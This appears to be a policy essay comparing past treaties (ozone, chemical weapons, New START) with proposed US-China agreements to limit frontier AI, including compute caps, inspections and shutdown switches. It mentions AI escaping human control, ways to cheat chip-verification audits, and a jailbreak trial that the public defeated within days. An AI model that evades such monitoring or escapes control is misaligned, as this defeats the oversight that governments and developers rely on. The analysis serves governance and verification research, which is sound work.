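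Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract willing states and hold them to their promise later, when breaking it becomes tempting. Early reforms may even be an effect of the treaty, if governments make them in order to join. Simmons had originally estimated that signing lowered the chance of restrictions by up to 27 percentage points, while von Stein estimated 13. Simmons and Hopkins found that most of this difference came from modelling choices other than the correction for selection. With von Stein's other choices held fixed, that correction lowered the estimate only from 16.4 to 12.9 points for countries a year past their last restriction.

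Simmons and Hopkins then compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and found an effect close to the original. Simmons was defending her own result, but the criticism of von Stein's method is specific, and even von Stein's estimate isn't zero. The article probably did restrain some governments, though all of these estimates are far below the raw gap of 50 points between members and non-members.

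### Is compliance high because treaties ask for little?

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that governments normally keep their treaties and seldom break them on purpose. Officials do not have time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every rule, so they follow the rules unless someone makes a strong case against doing so. Negotiators have also usually shaped the text around their governments' interests. When a state falls short, the usual reasons are vague wording, a lack of money or skilled staff, or the time it takes to change an economy. Chayes and Chayes therefore recommend clarifying the rules, helping the state comply and making its conduct more visible. They call high compliance an assumption rather than a proven fact, because nobody can say how to weigh the borders Iraq respected against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

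Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good but explain it differently. States can choose treaties of little depth, which ask for only small departures from what they would have done anyway. The paper's analogy is a school board member who finds no more mistakes at concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals and concludes that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

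Deeper treaties are harder to sustain because countries gain more by cheating on them. In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each can punish a violation by returning to high tariffs. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the immediate gain from cheating becomes too large.

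Cold War arms control gives some support to the view that states comply with treaties mainly when the treaties require little change. The 1972 interim agreement froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at about the number the two sides had or were already building. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let their total weapons grow by 50% to 70%. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required more, and its members cheated more. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%, and the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Observers could evidently count warships more reliably than judge their size, although Coe and Vaynman treat battleships as easy to watch without inspectors.

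World trade rules became stricter and gained stronger enforcement at the same time. A country that lost a trade dispute could once veto the ruling against it. Under the World Trade Organization, created in 1995, a ruling stood unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. Downs and colleagues take this as evidence that deeper cooperation needs more enforcement. The timing fits their theory but doesn't show that the stricter rules required stronger enforcement.

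Neither side can settle the dispute by counting violations. Chayes and Chayes mention the whaling convention, whose members kept within quotas so high that whale numbers crashed. They also accept that governments may choose looser terms when they doubt that others will comply, which is close to their critics' point. But they are more hopeful than their critics because a loose agreement can develop into a serious one.

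### Ozone: a weak start that grew stronger

The ozone treaties are the best example of such a start. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, governments agreed to cooperate on research into damage to the ozone layer but set no limits on the chemicals responsible. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1999. In 1990 the parties agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

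Parties to the Montreal Protocol could tighten its limits quickly because a two-thirds majority can speed up cuts in chemicals the protocol already covers. The new schedule binds every party without further ratification. Adding a new chemical still requires an ordinary amendment.

Companies had reasons to cooperate. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, expected regulation in the United States and preferred limits that also bound its European competitors. It could also hope to sell substitutes at higher prices. European producers resisted longer. Substitutes were not ready for every use in 1987, but the prospect of a shrinking CFC market gave companies a reason to develop them.

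The protocol also banned members from trading CFCs with states that had not joined. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, the promise of a fund to cover their additional costs. China and India joined only after the parties had agreed on the fund. Barrett's model describes an incentive to stay outside a treaty, which the trade ban and the payments both weakened.

Downs and colleagues nevertheless class the protocol as shallow, and cite research finding that it mostly recorded cuts companies were prepared to make anyway. Most of the early cuts did come before ratification, though some producers may have made them because they expected the treaty. The judgement is fair for 1987 but fits the later history less well. *Lessons for COP30* credits the protocol with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, including in countries whose use of them was growing in the 1980s.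 Cheaper substitutes might have achieved part of this alone, but without the fund, a factory in a poor country had little reason to replace working equipment.

Compliance with the Montreal Protocol was also unusually easy to check. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Air samples helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China without needing permission to enter a factory. Emissions fell again after Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers.

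### Chemical weapons: inspectors and a determined violator

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons, as the biological convention does. Unlike that convention, it also created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members must declare any chemical weapons and the factories that made them, and destroy both under the inspectors' supervision. They must also declare civilian plants that handle certain chemicals above set quantities, and the OPCW inspects some of these plants every year.

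Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of violating the treaty can demand a challenge inspection at any site. The OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of the council vote to do so within 12 hours. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the procedure's value as a deterrent is hard to judge.

Eight states declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. It finished 11 years after the treaty's final deadline, mainly because safe destruction was slow, expensive and unpopular with people living nearby. Chayes and Chayes describe this kind of failure. The other members responded with reporting and supervision instead of penalties.

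The treaty required less change from the United States than these figures suggest, because Congress had already ordered most of the old stockpile destroyed in 1985. The inspections of private industry were a bigger change. American chemical companies accepted them, helped design them and lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty, partly because its trade restrictions would have reduced their export sales if the Senate had rejected it.

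Syria deliberately violated the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Investigators later found that Syrian forces had kept using chlorine and sarin, and the OPCW concluded that Syria's declaration was incomplete. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme.

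Russia used its Security Council veto in 2017 to end the joint UN and OPCW investigation that had blamed Syria for chemical attacks. The OPCW's members can decide by vote, so in 2018 they gave the organisation the power to identify attackers itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. These steps established who was responsible but did not stop the attacks when they were most frequent. Removing 1,300 tonnes of chemicals still left Assad with far less to use. The threat of force probably did more than the treaty to bring about the removal, but without the OPCW nobody would have had staff and procedures ready to do the work.

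The biological ban has nothing comparable, partly because the weapons differ. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, so a limit on quantities can constrain a military programme without affecting small laboratories. Such a limit would not work for bacteria, because they multiply. The United States also wanted to shield its biotechnology companies from inspectors under the failed biological protocol, whereas its chemical companies accepted inspectors. The Conference on Disarmament negotiated the chemical convention by consensus too, so consensus does not explain the whole contrast.

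### New START: good inspections, bad relations

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, meaning warheads on long-range missiles or assigned to bombers. Satellite images could show the number of missile silos and submarines, but not how many warheads a missile carried. The treaty therefore allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, along with regular exchanges of data.

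When the treaty took effect in February 2011, Russia declared 1,537 warheads, already under the warhead limit, while the United States declared 1,800. Russia's count rose to almost 1,800 in 2016 as it brought new missiles into service, then fell to 1,444 by February 2018, when both sides had to be under the limit. Anyone who compared the limit only with Russia's arsenal in 2011 would have classed the treaty as shallow and missed a constraint that seems to have mattered seven years later.

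The inspections paused in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine in the war, but said Russia would keep to the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and stopped sharing its own data in return. By early 2025, American officials could no longer confirm that Russia was within the warhead limit, although they thought any excess was small.

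New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump called for a new and better treaty instead. Russia then said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, but inspectors cannot check whether it does. START I had also expired before its successor took effect, but by then, in 2009, the two sides were already negotiating New START.

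The inspections did not fail for technical reasons. Each side could still match a build-up by the other, which was enough to discourage a sudden expansion and may explain why Russia promised to keep to the limits after it had shut out the inspectors. But that threat gave Russia no reason to keep admitting American inspectors during a war in which the United States was arming its opponent.

### Which of these conditions does AI share?

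| Condition | Ozone | Chemical weapons | New START | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint costs members little | Yes, as substitutes improved | For most members | Yes, given the size of both arsenals | No, for a general limit on capability |
| Outsiders can detect violations | Yes, by sampling the air | Large programmes, with inspectors | Launchers by satellite; warheads with inspectors | Large data centres, but not what they run |
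| Major companies benefit | Yes, from selling substitutes | Yes, by keeping export markets | Not a major factor | Few would benefit |
| Breaking or avoiding the treaty is costly | Loss of trade | Some loss of trade | The rival may build up too | The rival may resume racing |

The three treaties did not share every condition, but in each, the most important members gave up little by complying, and someone outside each government could check at least part of what it did. New START suggests that these two conditions are not enough when relations between the two main parties collapse. Because the three cases were chosen for having achieved something, they can't show which conditions are necessary. The biological weapons ban also required members to give up little at the start, but it included no checks on compliance.

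AI resembles nuclear weapons in that two states matter most, each could respond to a breach with one of its own, and the technology depends on physical equipment. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, several of which propose controlling advanced chips much as governments control uranium and plutonium. Mauricio Baker argues in one of them that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become no harder than with a nuclear one if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and someone who copies a finished model doesn't need the chips that trained it.

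Hatz also lists the role of private companies and the speed of AI progress among the differences. Governments owned the warheads that New START counted, and those warheads earned no profit. An AI company that accepts a limit on capability gives up products it wants to sell and, unlike DuPont, has no substitutes to sell in their place. If Downs and colleagues are right, a limit this costly needs a correspondingly strong penalty for cheating.

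Governments also disagree about the danger of AI. Any government could examine the measurements of ozone loss over Antarctica, and governments had seen what poison gas did in the First World War. According to one work in Hatz's review, the superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and China have no comparable shared view of AI, as Trump's and Xi's positions in Shenzhen showed.

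How far AI lacks these conditions depends on what a treaty would restrict. A general cap on capability would heavily burden the leading companies and states. A ban on releasing models that give strangers working instructions for a nerve agent would burden them far less, because almost no legitimate customer needs that ability and developers have their own reasons to prevent it. By Downs's measure, such a ban would be shallow for careful developers, but it could still change how careless ones behave.

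## What would an AI safety agreement have to say, and where would it be resisted?

Researchers have already drafted treaties to limit frontier AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous development, with principles borrowed from the nuclear and chemical treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a much fuller draft, with 15 articles and a commentary on each. It was written by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who fear that superintelligence would escape human control. They concede that governments are not yet willing to adopt it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the If Anyone Builds It website, describes its drafters as "not well-versed in international law".

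Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a scenario rather than a legal text. In the project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for a "verified slowdown". In hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, governments first declare their compute, all new training then stops while they negotiate, and training resumes under common rules.

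| Subject | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades | Delay superintelligence until about 2040 |
| Limit | Ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations | A ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together |
| Research on better methods | Ban on work that advances general-purpose AI | Companies publish their methods |
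| Regulator | An international technical body under a US-China council | Each country regulates its own companies |
| After a breach | Sanctions, then sabotage or military action | Each country can destroy the other's newer data centres |
| Duration | Unlimited, with 12 months' notice to leave | One or two decades |

### The limit on training

The draft measures training by the number of operations, or calculations, it takes. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Existing models may receive up to 10²³ operations of further training. These limits are strict. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ operations, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

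The leading companies would object, and so would the American government, because the agreement, as its drafters acknowledge, gives up the US lead. Semafor reported that accelerationists, who want faster AI development, had already criticised Plan A, which is milder. Opponents would probably ask for a higher limit instead of rejecting the clause. If the limit were above every training run that companies have planned, governments could announce a cap that would change nothing for several years.

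They could also widen the exceptions. The draft lets the technical body's director exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that seem safe, unless the United States or China vetoes the exemption. A company might then present a general-purpose model as a medical one.

Governments would also resist the draft's definition of superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No one could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build it. A government could ask for proof of intent instead, which would sound fairer, but intent would be as hard to prove as it is with biological weapons.

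Plan A's capability ceiling is closer to the actual danger, but the two governments would have to agree on which tests to use and what score is too high. The country whose companies were nearest the ceiling would have the most reason to dispute the results.

### What better algorithms do to the limit

A fixed compute limit weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. They would let anyone run up to 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips without monitoring. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. The table applies the estimate to a model that needs 10²⁴ operations when the limit takes effect.

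| Years later | Operations needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

By the fifth year the run needs no approval, and a lawful run of 10²⁴ operations achieves what would once have taken 2.4 × 10²⁶. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

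The draft therefore bans research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways to train across small, scattered clusters. Universities and chip designers would object, and in the United States they could argue that the ban violates freedom of speech. The closest American precedent is a 1946 law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as someone produces it, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional. Negotiators would probably weaken the ban to a duty to restrict research "in accordance with domestic law". The US government might then comply by withdrawing federal grants, as it did with dangerous pathogen research, even though companies pay for most frontier AI work.

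Plan A would instead make companies publish how they train their models, which should speed up safety research and make cheating easier to notice. It also tries to make AI progress depend on adding chips rather than improving methods, because inspectors can count chips. Companies would want to protect their trade secrets and would probably publish only what they considered "non-sensitive", the word used in the Paris Call.

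One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that publication would help someone discover how to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Another replied that if American and Chinese officials shared such a discovery in secret, each government could use it without the other knowing. A defender of the plan added that limiting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The objection to secret sharing is serious, but it assumes that governments could keep the secret. If they couldn't, the draft's ban would fail in the same way as Plan A's publication rule.

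### Military and state projects

The draft applies to governments as well as companies and has no exemption for national security. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies in both countries would want one, and governments obtained one in the Council of Europe's convention. Scher and colleagues propose a compromise that gives sensitive data centres more automated checks and fewer foreign inspectors.

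The compromise would fail if each government could decide which sites were sensitive. At the chip speeds the drafters assume, a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours. Negotiators would therefore need to cap the number of chips at sensitive sites as well as define "sensitive".

Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices to face severe political obstacles. Unlike a data centre, a drone moves around, its software can change overnight, and inspectors would learn how it is used in combat. An agreement on frontier AI would probably leave weapons to the talks in Geneva.

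### Who decides and who inspects

An Executive Council would run the draft agreement. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus. Each could also veto decisions of the technical body. A training run between the two thresholds would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, even if it took place in India or France. Other governments would be accepting inspections without a vote, so they would ask for seats on the council, but each new seat would add a veto under the consensus rule.

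The draft's most damaging weakness is that the council must approve any challenge inspection of a suspected hidden data centre by consensus. The United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory, and both would probably defend this veto. The Biological Weapons Convention has the same flaw. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters vote stops it, would avoid the problem. With two members, the equivalent rule would let an inspection go ahead unless both objected.

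Scher and colleagues' proposal provides some protection against a blocked inspection. Inspectors would already be working at declared sites, and both countries could use their own intelligence services. Once the council approved a challenge inspection, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the host could refuse individual inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

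An agreement also has to cover Taiwan's chip factories, but China would not accept Taiwan as a party. The drafters suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound and admit inspectors, as it does for nuclear material under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. China might still dispute any wording that implied Taiwan was a state.

Plan A has no common regulator, so governments would have to settle disagreements themselves. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how AI might keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi accepts a ban that also binds the United States. A critique called *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments sign agreements precisely to avoid settling each dispute by relative power. A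 reply on behalf of the Plan A team accepts that a better procedure would be welcome, but argues that openness about research would be an improvement even without one. That is true of an agreement limited to transparency, but less convincing when each side can also destroy the other's data centres.

### How inspectors could check compliance

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared chips are doing what their owners report, and that nobody has a large number of undeclared chips.

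| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records, satellite images and electricity use | Where chips are | Works for sites with 10,000 chips or more; doubtful at 1,000 |
| Inspectors on site | Whether chips are present, and whether they are off | Available now |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Available now, but nobody knows how well they would work |
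| Devices that read data passing between chips | Whether the work matches the declaration | Needs development |
| Power meters combined with repeated calculations | Whether declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Needs development |
| Security features inside chips | A record of what each chip did | Basic versions exist; versions that could resist a state need years |

Power meters and repeated calculations would work much like an audit. Suppose a company reports that a data centre spent a month answering customers' questions. Inspectors repeat random samples of that work on a small group of computers that both governments trust. If the answers match, the samples were real. The inspectors then estimate how much electricity all the declared work should have used and compare that with the meter readings. If the declared work accounts for only 70% of the electricity, the company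 has to explain the rest.

Baker and colleagues list ways to cheat such an audit that researchers have not yet ruled out, such as designing data and code that pass a partial repetition. They think it will probably remain possible to get around both the monitoring devices and the features inside chips until researchers make substantial progress.

A cruder method is to slow the connections between chips. Training needs much faster connections than answering questions does, so chips joined by slow cables could answer questions but not train models, at least with the methods of 2025. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the draft would require the owner to switch them off. Companies would fight that rule harder than any other, but it would also give them a reason to help develop the monitoring devices.

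Estimates of how long that would take vary. Harack and colleagues think some data-centre rules could become verifiable within a few years, while Scher and colleagues expect secure features inside chips to take two to five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) puts Plan A's monitoring technology one or two years away, though its author contributed to the plan and has recommended grants to organisations developing the technology. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. A government could still propose starting with declarations alone, which would be cheaper, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI*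 (2025) warns that self-reporting is no substitute for outside oversight.

Inspectors would never find every chip, and Plan A assumes they could track 98.5%. A country with ten million H100s could then hide 150,000. Under Plan A that might be tolerable, because the declared projects keep advancing and a secret one would struggle to keep up. Plan A estimates that a secret project would need more than ten years to reach runaway progress. Under the draft, everyone else has stopped, and 150,000 chips could pass the training limit in about two hours. A halt at a low threshold therefore needs better detection than a managed slowdown does.

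The draft mainly provides for checks on training, because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models could not do much to help build superintelligence. Models have since taken on a growing share of AI research, so inspectors might also need to know what finished models are working on. That could let inspectors see what businesses and citizens ask the models. *Is it Actually a Deal?* raises this objection to Plan A, which would let only a small share of the world's chips run without keeping records. Privacy groups and companies would press for more private computing, which a cheater could use to hide violations.

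### What follows a breach

Under the draft, an accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order more monitoring, take chips away or call for sanctions, but the accused could block those measures if it sat on the council. As a last resort, any party could act alone against a project to build superintelligence, with cyberattacks, chip seizures or military strikes. The other parties would promise not to treat this as aggression, even if the target had never joined.

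Potential targets would object to the clause allowing attacks on data centres, and so would governments that oppose the use of force without the Security Council's approval. The drafters rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one in the ordinary sense. An agreement also cannot take away the rights of states outside it. Negotiators would probably replace the clause with a promise to consult the Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. The two countries could still attack a data centre, but nobody would know in advance what would provoke them.

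Plan A relies on each country's threat to disable or destroy the data centres its rival has built since the deal. Either each country would hold switches that could disable the other's new data centres, or both would build them in places where they could be destroyed without attacking the owner's homeland. In Kokotajlo's example, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada. If the deal collapsed, both would return to roughly the computing power they had at the start. This addresses the problem in Gan's game, where chips that accumulate during a pause make breakout faster.

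*Is it Actually a Deal?* compares these shutdown switches with nuclear deterrence and finds them less stable. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, while evidence of runaway AI would come from experts who disagree. A country whose economy depended less on AI might also use the switches to weaken its rival. The more dependent country, probably the United States, would therefore resist, or insist that both governments approve any shutdown. Joint approval would prevent a rash decision but would let a country that was cheating protect its own data centres by refusing consent.

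*Plan A by AI 2040* expresses hope that powerful AI will later help governments enforce promises, but predicts that these abilities will be weak when the deal begins. At that point, the two countries would also have the least experience of each other's compliance.

### How long it lasts and how a state can leave

None of the treaties on weapons, climate and ozone that Finke surveyed defines when its purpose is fulfilled and its limits should end. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state may withdraw. Leaving out an end condition is reasonable for a ban on biological weapons, which nobody wants to lift. But most advocates of an AI limit want to relax it once development is safe, and they have no agreed way to tell when that is.

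Finke finds that the conditions that best capture the danger are usually the hardest to verify. Governments could count AI accidents, for example, but a low count under a limit would not show that development without the limit was safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident. Governments could also require a model to resist attempts to make it produce harmful output. In one such trial, testers spent 3,000 hours on a system and none defeated it on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A panel of experts could weigh more evidence, but governments might not accept its verdict.

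He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date, and the council can change it only by consensus.

Deadlock would therefore have opposite results in the two schemes. Under the draft, either the United States or China could keep the limit in place by refusing to change it. Under Finke's proposal, a state could resume development by rejecting every condition and then refusing an extension. A government that expected to win a renewed race would prefer Finke's default, and negotiators may find it harder to agree on the default than on the conditions.

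Finke would also let a state leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members could leave in time to stay ahead if, as in his example, an outsider was catching up. He would omit the right to leave if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

The draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing and to hand over or disable its larger groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. A small country might accept this in return for access to AI. The United States and China almost certainly would not, and each would probably insist on a clause that required only notice. The drafters mention switches that would let each country shut off the other's chips, which would discourage withdrawal without depending on the departing state's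 cooperation.

### Should governments draft now or wait?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that agreements designed before governments' interests align will fail, and cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Chatham House took the opposite view in March 2026 and called for texts that governments could use in a crisis.

The naval treaty limited the battleships of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. It allowed Britain and the United States equal fleets and Japan a fleet three fifths as large, and it listed by name the ships each country had to scrap. Governments wanted to avoid the cost of a building race, so their interests aligned on that point. But the treaty limited the size and guns of each cruiser without limiting how many a country could build, and competition moved to cruisers. Japan came to resent its smaller share and gave notice in December 1934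 that it would withdraw. Under the treaty's rules, notice from any one country ended the treaty for all five, and it expired at the end of 1936.

This history supports Leicht's claim that a text cannot keep states cooperating once their interests diverge. It is weaker evidence against early drafting, because the powers negotiated the treaty when they wanted it, and it limited battleships for about 14 years. The shift to cruisers may be the more useful warning for AI, because a limit on compute alone would move competition to algorithms.

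The two positions are also partly compatible, because some preparation does not depend on the final terms. The draft's compute thresholds date from 2025 and will need revision as algorithms improve, but inspectors could use devices for monitoring data centres under almost any limit, and those devices take years to develop. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures and guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability. Governments could do this without first agreeing to any limits.

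Scher and colleagues argue that waiting is also risky because chips will spread, governments may build secret data centres, and more capable models will be harder to monitor. A crisis might make governments willing to act, but they would have to rely on whatever methods were ready at the time.

It is unclear whether interests are converging. Nolan (2026) reported that more than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta had asked Washington to help build a slowdown plan, but they do not speak for their companies or for any government. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Beijing probably won't feel it needs a deal, since China leads in many other industries and its AI models are only about eight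 months behind. If China caught up, Beijing would have less reason to want a deal and Washington would have more.

### Is a weak first agreement better than none?

Scher and colleagues suggest starting with joint declarations and limited exchanges of information, followed by advance notice of large training runs. Limits would come only after the United States and China had tested ways to check them. They point to the 1963 test-ban treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because these were hard to detect. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a simple cap on the electrical capacity of new data centres and argues that this would still bring a significant delay. Outsiders could check such a cap fairly easily, but it would not cover existing data centres, and it would allow more computing each year as chips did more work with the same electricity.

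Critics fear that a weak agreement would create false confidence. The George H. W. Bush administration made this argument against biological weapons inspections. Governments might treat an unverified declaration as proof of compliance, or tell voters that they had dealt with the problem. One reader of Plan A argued that merely watching AI companies and pressing them over bad practices would do little to reduce the danger.

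Both effects are possible, and which is more likely depends on the terms of the agreement. A promise to exchange views gives later negotiators nothing to build on. A register of chips, even an incomplete one, lets inspectors compare declarations with sales records, and running it trains people whom a stricter agreement would need. To limit false confidence, the parties could require the body that keeps the register to publish what it cannot account for. If sales records showed a million chips in a country that had declared 800,000, other governments would then know that 200,000 were missing from the declaration.
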